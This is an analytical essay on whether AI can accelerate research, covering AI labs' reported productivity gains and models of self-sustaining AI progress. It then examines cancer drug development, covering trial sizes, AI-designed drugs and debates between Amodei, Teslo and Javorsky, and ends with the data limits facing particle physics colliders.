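Both results rest on 27 observations, each covering one firm in one year, and some of the data are guesses because the laboratories don't publish how much computing power they use for research. Whitfill and Wu assumed that every firm always used a third as much for research as for training, the ratio in a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. Epoch estimates that OpenAI used nine times as much for research as for training that year, though the two may define research differently. An error that stayed constant over time wouldn't affect the results, but a changing ratio could invalidate the second result in particular, because the assumption effectively fixes the number of large experiments each firm could run.

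Whitfill and Wu don't choose between the answers. Allowing for the size of the best models reversed the result, which counts against the first answer because this shouldn't have happened if raw computing power were the right measure. The true elasticity may also depend on how good the researchers are. Whitfill and Wu's model holds constant how well researchers can predict a large model's behaviour from small experiments. An AI that could learn as much from an experiment a tenth of the size could run ten times as many on the same chips, so better thinking would ease the bottleneck in a way that a greater quantity of thinking could not.

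### What the laboratories report about themselves

AI companies have published several figures on how much AI speeds up their own research, but these companies also sell the models being measured.

| Company | What it reported | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Speed-up on one task that involves training code | About 52-fold |
| Anthropic | Lines of code merged per engineer per day, mid-2026 compared with 2024 | About 8 times as many |
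| Anthropic | Staff's own estimate of how much more productive Claude makes them | About 4 times |
| Anthropic | Acceleration of its progress overall | No sustained doubling |
| OpenAI | Share of research computing power that goes to running AI for internal coding, after six months | 100 times as large |

The figures get smaller as they come closer to measuring progress, just as they did from code to releases. They are compatible because, by Amdahl's law, a 52-fold speed-up on work that takes a tenth of a project's time shortens the project by less than 10 per cent. Some of these tasks also have a limit on how much the result can improve, however intelligent the AI is. For example, code that already runs at half of a chip's theoretical maximum speed can be made at most twice as fast on that chip.

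OpenAI's figure measures the company's input rather than its output. A share that grew 100-fold must have started at 1 per cent or less, so it could still be fairly small. The growth does suggest that OpenAI found the work worth paying for. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* treats Anthropic's fourfold figure as very likely too high. In a survey by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, technical workers estimated their own gains at 1.4 to 2 times.

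Anthropic compared its models' judgement with that of human researchers on decisions in AI research, such as what to do next. Models from 2025 did better than the humans half of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did better 64 per cent of the time in April 2026. If that result holds outside the company, deciding which experiments to run may soon stop being a human bottleneck. That would help most if good decisions can substitute for computing power.

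### Could AI progress sustain itself?

AI progress would be self-sustaining if it kept accelerating with no additional researchers or chips. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, this requires better AI to add to research effort faster than further progress gets harder.

The paper measures capability with an index from Epoch AI that combines scores on many benchmarks. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7. Here is how the calculation works, in round numbers:

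1. Researchers make their algorithms twice as efficient, so that a given model needs half the computing power to train.
2. With the same chips, they can now build a model that scores about 4.5 points higher.
3. They have used up some of the easier ideas, so they need about twice as much research effort to keep improving at the same rate.
4. The better model therefore has to double their research effort, which takes roughly 15 per cent for each of the 4.5 points.

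The paper estimates the actual gain at about 9 per cent a point. This assumes that Anthropic's staff now work four times as fast with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. At 9 per cent a point, doubling the efficiency of the algorithms raises research effort by only about half, and progress slows down unless the laboratory adds people or chips. This suggests that AI progress is not yet self-sustaining, although the feedback seems to be getting stronger.

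This answer is uncertain. The fourfold gain is probably exaggerated, and engineering is only part of research, so the true figure could be well below 9 per cent. But 9 per cent is an average over more than a year. If the whole gain had come from the last eight points, each would have added 19 per cent, which is above the threshold.

The threshold depends on how fast algorithms have been improving. The paper assumes that their efficiency triples each year, a 2024 estimate that covers only the first stage of training. It also cites an estimate of ten times a year for the whole process. Using that figure in the formula, and changing nothing else, lowers the threshold to about 7 per cent, so the condition is met. Outsiders can't tell whether it is met in practice until the laboratories publish better data.

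AI might become extremely good at improving algorithms that a computer can score, but remain much worse at work where success is harder to define. According to the paper, this kind of narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term, with rapid advances in software and mathematics and slow progress in messier fields.

### More capable or more efficient?

Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that AI has to improve in both capability and efficiency at once. Capability is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do (the automation share), and efficiency is how much research AI does per chip on those tasks.

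A hypothetical laboratory has 100 human researchers and enough chips to do the work of another 1,000. If AI can do only half of the research tasks, even unlimited efficiency makes the laboratory at most about six times as productive as the 100 people alone, because they still have to do the other half. If AI instead learns to do every task but becomes no more efficient, the chips still do the work of 1,000 people, spread across more tasks, and the laboratory never exceeds the equivalent of 1,100 researchers.

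Tadepalli estimates a return for each kind of improvement, and progress keeps accelerating only if that return is above one. The estimate for capability is 3.45, based mainly on METR's finding that the length of the tasks AI can complete has doubled every four to seven months. The estimate for efficiency is 1.07, barely above one, with a plausible range of 0.45 to 2.52. Tadepalli ran the model many times with different plausible values, and progress became self-sustaining in 49 per cent of the runs.

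The model includes only the computing power that runs AI researchers, so the 49 per cent figure should not be read as the actual chance of runaway progress. The model leaves out possible shortages of chips for experiments or training, and if Whitfill and Wu's second estimate is right, the true chance is lower. The more useful finding is that the result depends heavily on how quickly efficiency improves. Progress never became self-sustaining in the fifth of runs where efficiency improved most slowly, but it did in 85 per cent of runs in the fastest fifth. Existing estimates of that speed differ by a factor of ten.

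Tadepalli's result is compatible with the finding that AI progress is not self-sustaining today. The 9 per cent figure measures how much recent models have helped researchers, whereas Tadepalli works out where current trends would eventually lead if they continued.

Both calculations hold the number of chips fixed, but the world's computing capacity for AI has been growing by a factor of about 3.3 a year, so progress can stay rapid without being self-sustaining. Better models also bring in revenue and investment, which pay for more chips. Those chips need data centres and electricity, and better algorithms help less with building and powering them. In the first three months of 2026, local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 data-centre projects in the United States.

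## Cancer drugs: fast ideas, slow cells and slower trials

An AI laboratory with enough chips can often find out within weeks whether an idea for training models works. A cancer drug takes about ten years to go from its first test in people to approval, and about 19 in 20 drugs that start such testing fail. People who disagree about AI and cancer mostly disagree about whether better thinking could shorten those ten years or would only make each drug more likely to succeed.

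### From a target to an approved drug

A new cancer drug goes through these steps:

1. Researchers choose a target, usually a protein that the cancer needs in order to grow.
2. Chemists find a molecule that acts on the target, then make and test many versions of it until one is potent and not obviously toxic.
3. The company gives the drug to animals, to see whether it shrinks tumours and what dose is dangerous.
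4. In phase I, doctors give it to a few dozen patients to find a safe dose.
5. In phase II, they give it to more patients, sometimes a few hundred, to see whether it does anything to the cancer.
6. In phase III, they compare it with the best existing treatment in hundreds or thousands of patients.
7. A regulator, such as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in the United States, reviews the results.

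The table shows how long these steps take and how many drugs pass them. The figures for the laboratory and animal work come from a 2010 model by Steven Paul and colleagues at the drug company Eli Lilly. The rest come from an industry analysis of trials between 2011 and 2020. Its times cover all diseases, but its pass rates are for cancer drugs.

| Step | Typical time | Share that pass | Thinking or waiting? |
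|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a target | Varies widely | Unknown | Thinking, plus slow experiments on cells |
| Finding and improving a molecule | 4.5 years | 51% | Design is thinking; making and testing each version is waiting |
| Animal tests | 1 year | 69% | Waiting |
| Phase I | 2.3 years | 49% | Waiting |
| Phase II | 3.6 years | 25% | Waiting |
| Phase III | 3.3 years | 48% | Waiting |
| Regulatory review | 1.3 years | 92% | Thinking by officials, and queues |

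OpenAI puts the average length of clinical trials at nearly 7.5 years, while the three phases in the table add up to 9.2. Planning a trial takes thought too, but most of the time is spent recruiting patients and following them.

By Amdahl's law, faster design alone would speed up drug development only a little. The steps with known times add up to 16 years. If an AI did the 4.5 years of work on the molecule instantly, the remaining steps would still take 11.5 years, making the whole process about 1.4 times as fast.

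Better guesses about which drugs will work would help more. Of 100 cancer drugs that enter phase I, about 49 reach phase II, 12 reach phase III and 5 win approval. Phase II is the hardest to pass, and three-quarters of the drugs that enter it fail, often because they do nothing useful in people. If AI doubled the share that pass phase II, about 10 of the 100 would win approval. Companies would need half as many attempts for each success, although each successful drug would take as long as before.

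### Fifty to a hundred years in five to ten

Amodei bases his forecast on AI acting as a "virtual biologist" that chooses experiments, directs robots or people to run them, and invents new methods of measurement. The forecast does not depend on AI designing molecules faster. Amodei thinks people commonly make the mistake of imagining AI as a tool for analysing data that biologists have already collected.

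He expects most of the acceleration to come from those new methods. He estimates that biologists make roughly one such major discovery a year, and that these discoveries account for more than half of the field's progress. His examples include better microscopes, cheap genome sequencing, the gene-editing tool CRISPR, and CAR-T therapy, in which doctors remove a patient's immune cells and reprogram them to attack a cancer. He thinks powerful AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often, which is how he arrives at his forecast of 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years.

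He offers three signs that the return to intelligence is high here:

- A very small number of researchers make these discoveries, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests skill and not luck.
- Scientists could have made many of them years earlier. They knew about CRISPR in bacteria in the 1980s but took another 25 years to turn it into a gene editor.
- The successful projects were often cheap, or afterthoughts that few people believed in, which suggests that ingenuity mattered more than money.

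He also thinks many of the discoveries don't depend on one another, so AIs could work on them in parallel. He is very sceptical of 100 years of progress in one year, because experiments and new equipment need a minimum number of rounds, and some of those rounds would go wrong.

He thinks cancer deaths and new cases could each fall by 95 per cent or more. He says that death rates have been falling by about 2 per cent a year, which puts the world on track to eliminate most cancer this century anyway. At that rate, the death rate would fall by 87 per cent in a century and by 95 per cent in about 148 years, so his hope for cancer is a little bolder than his general forecast.

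### Skill, luck and hindsight

Repeated success by one laboratory is fairly good evidence against pure luck if many laboratories could have made the discoveries. Suppose 10,000 laboratories have an equal chance of making each of 30 discoveries. The expected number of pairs of discoveries from the same laboratory is about 0.04, so even one repeat would be surprising. But if only 100 laboratories have the money and equipment to compete, chance alone would produce about four pairs.

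Amodei's examples fit both explanations. Karl Deisseroth, Edward Boyden and Feng Zhang all worked on the 2005 paper that helped launch optogenetics, a way of making neurons fire by shining light on them. Deisseroth later developed a way to make brains transparent, Boyden developed a way to enlarge tissue so that ordinary microscopes show more detail, and Zhang was among the first to edit human cells with CRISPR. They are obviously very talented, but they also started in the same well-equipped group at Stanford, and early success makes it easier to raise money and hire good people. In 2016 Roberta Sinatra and colleagues found that luck largely determines when in a career a scientist's most-cited paper appears, but that some scientists' papers consistently have more impact than others'. That consistency looks like skill, though it could partly reflect resources.

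The CRISPR example is weaker than it looks. In 1987 Japanese researchers noticed an odd stretch of repeated DNA whose purpose nobody knew. In 2005 several groups saw that the sequences between the repeats matched the DNA of viruses, which they could do only because other people had been sequencing viruses. In 2007 an experiment on yoghurt bacteria confirmed that this was an immune system. Emmanuelle Charpentier's group found the last missing component in 2011, and about a year later, in 2012, she, Jennifer Doudna and their colleagues published the programmable cutting tool. Even a brilliant scientist in 1990 could not have deduced the later findings, though she might have chosen the right experiments sooner.

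Hindsight also affects how we see the other neglected discoveries. Amodei mentions the years when other scientists gave little support to the work behind mRNA vaccines. We remember that story because the idea worked, and have forgotten most of the neglected ideas that didn't. Better judgement would have helped only if someone could have told the good ideas from the bad ones at the time. Some of the delay also came from having to persuade people to fund the work, which is a human constraint on Amodei's own list.

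Survivorship bias could also explain the cheap successes. Suppose 10,000 small projects each have a 0.1 per cent chance of a major discovery, and 50 large ones each have a 4 per cent chance. On average, the small projects will produce ten discoveries and the large ones two, so most discoveries will come from small projects even though each large project is 40 times as likely to make one. Cheap projects also rely on expensive shared resources. Governments spent billions of dollars on the Human Genome Project, and anyone with a computer can now use the result.

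The three signs still suggest that biology rewards unusually good choices about what to try, and people probably haven't made all of those choices yet. But they don't establish the tenfold figure, and they concern discoveries, not treatments. Amodei says that everything else in medicine mostly follows from the discoveries, which may be true in the long run. James Allison showed in 1996 that blocking a brake on the immune system could shrink tumours in mice, and the FDA approved a drug based on the idea in 2011. Researchers built the first CAR-T-like cells in the late 1980s, and the first approval came in 2017. If those delays stayed the same, a tenfold rise in discoveries would produce few extra cancer drugs within ten years.

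### AlphaFold and the distance from a structure to a drug

AlphaFold is the best evidence that AI can do things in biology that people couldn't. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and the shape determines what can stick to it. Working out a single shape in the laboratory can take years. In July 2021 Google DeepMind released AlphaFold's predictions for nearly every human protein. These included confident positions for about 58 per cent of the amino acids, whereas decades of experiments had covered 17 per cent.

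Predicting protein structures suited AI unusually well, according to Transformer, a publication about AI. Biologists had already built the Protein Data Bank, a huge, standardised collection of known structures. The answer was always a three-dimensional shape, and laboratories knew how to check it. Cancer is more than 200 diseases, no equivalent collection exists for it, and a treatment could be anything from a small molecule to a living cell.

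AlphaFold has had a real effect on research, but the size of that effect is hard to measure. An analysis by the Innovation Growth Lab, which Google DeepMind publicised in 2025, found that researchers who used AlphaFold submitted over 40 per cent more new experimental structures. People who adopt a new tool early may be more productive anyway, so the true effect could be smaller. Predictions can lead to more experiments rather than replace them, because a predicted shape can make an experiment easier to interpret, which lets a laboratory attempt proteins it would otherwise have avoided.

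The effect on approved drugs is too small to see so far, partly because five years is less time than a drug needs to get through trials. The other reason is that knowing a protein's shape helps chemists design a drug that binds to it, but poor binding is rarely why drugs fail in phase II. A drug can bind its target perfectly and still fail because the cancer didn't depend on that target or evolved a way to grow without it.

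### Drugs that AI helped to design

No drug described as AI-discovered has reached the market, according to Transformer. The term is loose, however. Faster, Please!'s *Must AI cure cancer?* reports on a Goldman Sachs study that counts a drug if AI played a central part in choosing its target, designing the molecule or finding a new use for an existing drug. By that standard there are about 100 candidates.

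Rentosertib, from Insilico Medicine, is the clearest example of a drug for which AI was used both to choose the target and to design the molecule. The company says it had a candidate ready for formal safety tests in about 18 months. The drug treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. In a phase II trial in China, doctors assigned 71 patients at random to one of three doses or a placebo for 12 weeks. The amount of air that patients could breathe out rose by an average of 98 millilitres at the highest dose and fell by 20 millilitres with the placebo. That is encouraging, but each group had only 17 or 18 people, and the trial's main purpose was to test safety.

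Zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill, has gone further. Nimbus and Schrödinger designed it with physics simulations and machine learning, and Takeda later bought it. In a 12-week phase II trial with 259 patients, about two-thirds of those on the two highest doses saw their psoriasis improve by at least 75 per cent, compared with 6 per cent on a placebo. In December 2025 Takeda reported success in two phase III trials with about 1,800 patients in total. Whether zasocitinib counts as an AI drug depends on how much the physics simulations contributed to its design.

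Relay Therapeutics used simulations of how proteins move to design a drug for breast cancers with a particular mutation. Patients in an early trial typically went about ten months before their cancer grew. The trial had no comparison group, so it can't show how much of that time was due to the drug. The company began a phase III trial in 2025 to find out.

Other AI drug projects have failed. Recursion, which uses AI to find drugs by analysing images of cells, tested REC-994 on 62 people with a disease of the brain's blood vessels. Early scans looked promising, but longer follow-up did not confirm the improvement, and the company dropped the drug in 2025. Exscientia stopped work on an AI-designed cancer drug in 2023 because it doubted that any dose would be both safe and effective enough.

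In 2024, Madura Jayatunga and colleagues counted trial results for AI-discovered drugs across the industry. Of the 24 drugs that had finished phase I, 21 succeeded, far above the usual rate of about one-half. Only ten had finished phase II, and four of those succeeded, compared with a usual rate of about 29 per cent. With so few drugs, the true phase II rate could be anywhere from about 12 to 74 per cent.

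The Goldman Sachs study put the overall success rate at about 10 per cent, against about 6 per cent historically, with the biggest gains in phases I and II. If no AI-discovered drug has reached the market, that 10 per cent must partly be a projection. The comparison may also overstate AI's advantage, because an existing drug with a new use has usually passed safety tests already, and many AI companies choose well-understood targets, for which drugs succeed more often whoever designs them.

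Goldman Sachs expects AI to cut total costs by 25 to 30 per cent and shorten drug development by about three years, or 20 to 25 per cent, with half of the time saved in the discovery phase. These gains would be very valuable to drug companies and patients, but they would fall far short of making progress ten times as fast.

### Better laboratory models or more candidates?

Drug research has become much less productive even as its tools have improved. The cost of developing a new drug has roughly doubled every nine years since about 1950. Jack Scannell and colleagues named this trend Eroom's law in 2012, spelling "Moore" backwards to contrast it with Moore's law, the rapid improvement of computer chips.

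Over the same decades, chemists learned to make and test molecules thousands of times faster. If a shortage of candidates had been the bottleneck, drugs should have become cheaper to develop. Scannell argues that they did not because the tests used to choose drugs are poor. Companies try candidates on cells in dishes and on animals, and what works there often fails in people.

He and Jim Bosley quantified this in 2016 by comparing the value of testing more candidates with the value of a laboratory model whose results correlate better with results in patients. In a simplified version of their comparison, a company tests some candidates in mice and picks the one that does best. If mouse and human results both follow a bell curve, the chosen drug's average human result is the correlation between the two multiplied by how far the best mouse result is above the average. The table gives that human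 result in standard deviations above the average candidate.

| Candidates tested | Correlation of 0.4 | Correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.30 | 1.62 |
| 10,000 | 1.54 | 1.93 |

Raising the correlation from 0.4 to 0.5 helps more than testing ten times as many candidates. If the correlation is zero, the company does no better than picking a candidate at random, however many it tests.

This may also explain why productivity fell. A dish of bacteria is a good model of an infection, because an antibiotic that kills bacteria in the dish will often kill them in the patient. Companies used good models like this to find good drugs decades ago, and were left with the diseases that lack good models. Many laboratory tumours are grown from cells that have lived in dishes for years and no longer behave much like the original cancer.

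If Scannell is right, using AI to design a million molecules and check them against the same mice will disappoint. AI could help a great deal, though, by working out why results in mice often don't hold in people, or by learning to predict human results directly. His argument therefore allows for a high return to intelligence, as long as the intelligence is used to improve the tests. Amodei hopes for such improvements, including better animal and cell models, or even simulations, that would reduce the need for repeated trials in people. But nobody can tell whether a new model or simulation predicts human results without comparing it with human results, which come from trials. Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* (2026) argues that anyone who uses a computer model to support a drug's approval should first test the model against real patients' outcomes, not just against other models.

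### How many deaths a trial has to count

Patients in a cancer trial would die at different times even if every treatment were the same, so a trial has to count enough deaths to distinguish a real effect from chance. Statisticians usually accept a 5 per cent risk of declaring a useless drug different from the treatment it is compared with, and want an 80 per cent chance of detecting a drug that works. If half of the patients get the new drug, the number of deaths needed is about

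deaths = 31.4 / (ln r)²

Here r is the death rate on the new drug divided by the death rate on the old treatment, and ln is the natural logarithm. The 31.4 is 4 × (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 and 0.84 come from the two percentages.

| Reduction in the death rate | r | Deaths needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 2,830 |
| 20% | 0.8 | 630 |
| 30% | 0.7 | 247 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 65 |
| 75% | 0.25 | 16 |

Suppose half of the patients on the old treatment die within a year. If all patients joined on the same day, a trial of a drug that cuts the death rate by 20 per cent would need about 19 months to reach 630 deaths among 1,000 patients. A trial of a drug that halves the death rate could finish in about six months with 300 patients. At 40 patients a month, recruitment would also take less than eight months instead of more than two years.

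This supports Amodei's argument that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work. He says the average cancer drug adds a few months of life and has serious side effects, so it takes a huge study to tell whether it is worth having. When a drug works very well, trials can go much faster, as they did with the COVID-19 vaccines.

Imatinib, a pill for chronic myeloid leukaemia, is an example from cancer. In the first trial, blood counts returned to normal in 53 of the 54 patients who were in the chronic phase of the disease and took an adequate dose. The FDA approved the drug in May 2001 on evidence that the cancerous cells were disappearing, without waiting to see whether patients lived longer. Approval came less than three years after the first patient took it, which is still much longer than the year or so that Amodei has in mind for a drug.

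The Moderna and Merck vaccine for melanoma shows the opposite difficulty. An algorithm helps to choose the mutations that each patient's vaccine targets, and some people have called the vaccine a discovery by AI, which Transformer calls a huge stretch because trials in people began before ChatGPT existed. In a phase II trial of 157 patients, the vaccine reduced the rate of relapse or death by 44 per cent. By the formula, a trial needs about 94 relapses or deaths to detect an effect that large reliably. This trial had only 44 at its first main analysis, so the result fell just short of the usual standard of proof, and the companies needed a phase III trial with more than 1,000 patients.

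No matter how good a drug is, testing it takes time. If only 2 per cent of patients die each year without the drug, as may happen after surgery for an early cancer, a trial of 1,000 patients needs about four and a half years to count 65 deaths, even if the drug halves the death rate. Small trials also miss rare harms. A side effect that affects one patient in 1,000 would probably not appear among the 150 people who take the drug in a 300-patient trial. To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once, doctors would have to treat about 3,000 people. Side effects that take five years to develop will not show up in a shorter trial, however many patients it includes.

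### A drug that works and a drug that works well

In his February 2026 interview with Patel, Amodei guessed that trials would take about a year once AI designed better drugs. In *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*, the geneticist Ruxandra Teslo replies that he has confused a trial's chance of success with its speed. Researchers still have to recruit 1,000 patients at ten hospitals, ship the drug at the right temperature and satisfy the regulator, however confident they are in the drug.

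She is right that the two are different, but the size of a drug's effect also matters. If every drug an AI designed were certain to cut the death rate by 20 per cent, companies would never waste a trial on a drug that doesn't work, but each trial would still have to run until 630 patients had died. If the drugs halved the death rate instead, each trial would need a tenth as many deaths. Amodei's argument depends on drugs with this larger effect. Teslo accepts that trials can stop early when a drug is overwhelmingly effective, but she doesn't think this is a general solution.

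Osteoporosis is evidence for Teslo's argument. Researchers have an unusually good rat model for the disease, and 83.7 per cent of phase III trials of osteoporosis drugs succeed, compared with 57.8 per cent across all diseases. By Scannell's argument the field should be thriving, but Teslo counts only two drugs in late-stage development. Fractures are uncommon and unpredictable, so a trial has to follow 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years, at a cost of $500 million to $1 billion. Companies know how to find a drug that works, but most have decided that proving it works isn't worth the money.

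Cancer is better placed because trials can produce results sooner. Doctors can use a surrogate endpoint, such as whether a tumour has shrunk, in place of survival. Teslo cites a 2015 study that found the FDA relied on surrogates in 92 per cent of approvals for blood cancers and about half of those for solid tumours. Blood cancers attracted 112 per cent more private research money. The study estimated that getting a treatment to market a year sooner raises research investment by 7 to 23 per cent.

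A surrogate only helps if it predicts what patients care about. In 2008 the FDA gave provisional approval to Avastin for advanced breast cancer because it delayed tumour growth. Later trials did not show that patients lived longer, and in 2011 the agency withdrew the approval. AI might find better surrogates by looking for patterns across many trials. But Teslo describes a 12-year effort to get regulators to accept bone density as a surrogate in osteoporosis. The obstacles were ownership and funding rather than science, since the data belonged to many companies and nobody had much reason to pay for something that all of them could use.

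Amodei and Teslo want different reforms. In an essay of June 2026, Amodei predicted that many treatments would soon "work really well out of the blue", and asked regulators not to be excessively sceptical of them. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) notes that he also asked for tighter government control of AI in the same essay. Teslo mainly wants more and faster early trials, because researchers learn how a disease behaves from small studies in people. In Australia, most early trials can start once an ethics committee approves them and the sponsor notifies the regulator. People in the industry told her that this is about twice as fast as in the United States.

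### Is intelligence what cancer research lacks?

In *How AI Can, and Can't, Cure Cancer*, the physician Emilia Javorsky (2026) argues that data, regulation and incentives, rather than intelligence, limit progress against cancer. She works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against the race to build superintelligence, so like Amodei she has a stake in the answer. She is enthusiastic about existing AI tools, such as those that predict whether a compound is toxic or find early tumours in scans.

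Her main evidence is that medicine has already gained a great deal of intelligence with little improvement in results. She writes that medical knowledge was doubling every 50 years in the 1950s and, by some estimates, every 73 days by 2020, while cancer deaths and drug approvals stayed largely flat. In an interview with the Center for Humane Technology, she added that there are more scientists than laboratory benches.

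This evidence is weak. The 73-day figure was a projection from 2011, and taken literally it would mean medical knowledge now grows 32-fold every year. The number of Americans who die of cancer has stayed at around 600,000 a year, but the population is larger and older. Adjusted for age, the death rate has fallen by about a third since 1991, partly because fewer people smoke. The FDA approved about 24 new drugs a year in the 2000s and about 46 a year in the decade to 2024. Her point about lab benches is stronger. If scientists already outnumber the places to run experiments, extra thinkers of the same quality will add little. Amodei would answer that the AI systems he envisions would be much better thinkers and would need fewer experiments.

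Javorsky's argument about data is stronger. An AI can't work out biology from a short list of rules, so somebody has to measure what happens in the body. Hospitals designed their electronic records for billing, and by her account up to 70 per cent of biomedical findings fail to replicate. An AI trained on the published literature would learn the mistakes too. She also says that simulating one person for a week would take the age of the universe, even with the whole Earth covered in chips. That matters less, because AlphaFold didn't simulate every atom either. It learned a shortcut instead, but it needed a very good set of examples.

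Other experts disagree about how bad cancer's data are. Fidji Simo, who co-founded a company that collects biological data, expects AI to do particularly well in cancer because decades of investment have produced large datasets on genes, scans and outcomes (quoted in Webull's *ChronicleBio Cofounder Fidji Simo Says AI Could Transform Disease Treatment*). Trey Ideker, who leads a government-funded cancer programme, says cancer is short of data compared with other uses of AI, because researchers have only what hospitals can and will share (quoted in Roytburg, 2025, *The U.S. just bet $1 billion*). Both could be right, because researchers have sequenced many tumours, but an AI that chooses treatments also needs to know what each patient received and what happened next, and those records are often kept in different places. Ideker thinks AI will match every patient to the best existing treatment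 by 2030, but he would bet against it designing new drugs for individual patients by then.

The problems of regulation and data partly overlap. Javorsky complains that a drug which works remarkably well in 30 per cent of patients may fail its trial and never reach them. Suppose a drug halves the death rate in that 30 per cent and does nothing for the others. The death rate across all patients falls by about 15 per cent at first, and a trial would need roughly 1,190 deaths to detect that. If a test could identify the right patients beforehand, a trial that enrolled only them would need 65 deaths. Herceptin reached the market this way in 1998, after trials in women whose breast cancers made too much of a protein called HER2. Finding such a test means spotting a pattern in complicated data, so more intelligence could shorten the trial without any change in the law.

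The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *F Cancer*, agrees with much of Javorsky's essay but thinks she underrates how much better the algorithms need to become. He quotes David Ricks, the head of Eli Lilly, who says that current language models are not particularly good at biology and chemistry because they learned from human language. If Ricks is right, a shortage of intelligence is also holding back cancer research. A reader commenting on Teslo's article at Asimov Press similarly objects that critics have in mind today's drug-design programs, not the far more capable system Amodei describes. The objection is fair, but even such a system would need experimental measurements.

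More intelligence helps least with incentives. In 2020, researchers reported using AI to identify halicin, a promising antibiotic. Javorsky says patients still can't get it because antibiotics aren't profitable, since doctors have to use new ones sparingly to prevent resistance. She also mentions tanespimycin, a cancer drug that was difficult to make and whose patent was due to expire too soon to justify more trials. A better chemist might have found a cheaper way to make it, but could not have extended the patent.

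In IEEE Spectrum's *Do We Really Need Smarter AI to Cure Cancer?* (2026), Javorsky says that society is overinvesting in computing and underinvesting in tools for measuring biology and in large, high-quality datasets. She compares the National Cancer Institute's $7.2 billion budget with the $540 billion that she expects private investors to spend on building superintelligence in 2026. The comparison exaggerates the imbalance, because it leaves out what drug companies spend on research, and because most of that $540 billion would not otherwise have gone to cancer. But her conclusion doesn't depend on it, because if AI can already suggest more experiments than laboratories can run, patients will benefit more from money spent on running them than on generating more suggestions.

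## Particle physics and weather: missing data and limits to prediction

Particle physics and weather forecasting are the standard examples of missing data and unpredictability, two of the five factors on Amodei's list. Particle physicists may have to wait twenty years for a new accelerator, whereas a cancer laboratory can often buy more measurements within months. Weather forecasters face a limit to prediction that textbooks usually attribute to the atmosphere itself. Both obstacles are real, but they hold back less of the work in each field than people often suppose.

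### Why many theories fit the same data

The Standard Model describes the known particles and the forces between them other than gravity, and it agrees with almost every accelerator measurement so far. But as the physicist Canelli (2026) explains in *Europe wants to build the biggest particle accelerator on Earth*, it can't account for dark matter, the invisible material whose gravity helps hold galaxies together, or for why the universe contains almost no antimatter. Theorists have proposed many new particles to fill these gaps.

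Physicists can't use the existing data to choose among most of the proposals. The motion of stars suggests that each litre of space near the Earth holds dark matter with about 300 times the mass of a proton. That could be one particle as heavy as 300 protons, or 300,000 particles that each have a thousandth of a proton's mass. Either would exert the same gravity, which is the only effect of dark matter that anyone has detected.

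Accelerators have a similar problem. A particle too heavy for an accelerator to make can still slightly change how other particles behave. The size of the change depends only on g²/M², where M is the particle's mass and g is how strongly it interacts, so a particle with a mass of 10 and a strength of 1 has the same effect as one with a mass of 20 and a strength of 2. Physicists can't distinguish the two by measuring this change, however well they analyze the result. They need either enough energy to make the particle or a second measurement that depends differently on g and M.

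The W boson, for example, is a particle that causes some radioactive decays. For decades, physicists could learn only the ratio of its interaction strength to its mass from those decays. Neutrino experiments in the 1970s supplied the missing information, which let theorists predict the mass. Physicists found the W in 1983, with a mass close to the prediction.

More theories don't help when a measurement is ambiguous. In December 2015, two experiments at the Large Hadron Collider, CERN's proton collider near Geneva, reported a few more pairs of photons than expected, possibly from a new particle. Theorists wrote about 500 papers on the excess in eight months. Then the experiments collected roughly four times as much new data, and the excess disappeared. Advanced AI could have written the papers much faster, but physicists would still have had to wait for the new data to find out whether the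 excess was real.

### The next collider

In May 2026 CERN's governing council named the Future Circular Collider as its preferred successor to the LHC. CERN aims to decide by 2028 whether to build it, and expects the LHC to run until 2041 (CERN, 2026). The new machine would collide electrons with positrons, their antiparticles, in a ring 90.7 kilometres around.

The first stage of CERN's proposed collider would cost 15 billion Swiss francs, or about $19 billion, according to Swissinfo's *Can CERN’s $19bn effort to rewrite physics survive a fracturing world?* Member states would pay half, private donors have promised €860 million, and CERN hopes for €3 billion from the European Union, which leaves a gap of roughly 4 billion francs. In October, WinFuture's *Nachfolger des LHC* (2026) reported that Germany, CERN's largest contributor, doubted whether the project was affordable, and that the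 collider might start in the late 2040s. Superinteressante's *Comitê oficializa planos de construir o maior acelerador de partículas do mundo* (2026) gives a start date of 2045.

A second stage, after about 2070, would use the same tunnel to collide protons at about seven times the LHC's energy. *CERN member states*, from the Dutch particle physics institute Nikhef, puts the whole project's cost at €15 billion to €34 billion, depending on what CERN builds. A physicist who is 25 in 2026 would be in her forties when the first machine started and about 70 when the second did.

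According to CERN Courier's *CERN Council updates the European Strategy* (2026), the first stage would produce an expected 6 trillion Z bosons, heavy relatives of the photon, over 15 years. CERN's previous electron collider made about 17 million. Random error shrinks with the square root of the number of events, so 350,000 times as many events would make it about 600 times smaller. Because the effect of a heavy particle falls with the square of its mass, the experiments could in principle detect signs of particles about 24 times as heavy as before. In practice, imperfect detectors and calculations would cancel much of that gain.

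A smarter AI would not shorten the wait for a new collider by much. Canelli notes that the LHC took 15 years from approval to operation, even though its tunnel already existed.

Physics determines how large a collider must be, but governments decide when to build it. In 1993 the US Congress cancelled a collider, already under construction, that would have reached about three times the LHC's energy. China has put off a decision on its own 100-kilometre ring until 2030. A good part of what physicists call a shortage of data therefore comes from a lack of money and political agreement.

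### What better thinking can add before then

Physicists can learn more from the collisions they already produce by choosing better which ones to record. Bunches of protons cross in the LHC up to 40 million times a second, but each of the large experiments can store only a few thousand of the resulting events a second. Each experiment's electronics have a few millionths of a second to make the first selection, and nobody can recover what they discard. Increasing the share of events kept from a rare process from 40 to 80 per cent yields as many more of those events as running the collider for twice as long. In 2024 the CMS experiment began using a neural network at this stage to pick out unusual collisions without a description of what to look for.

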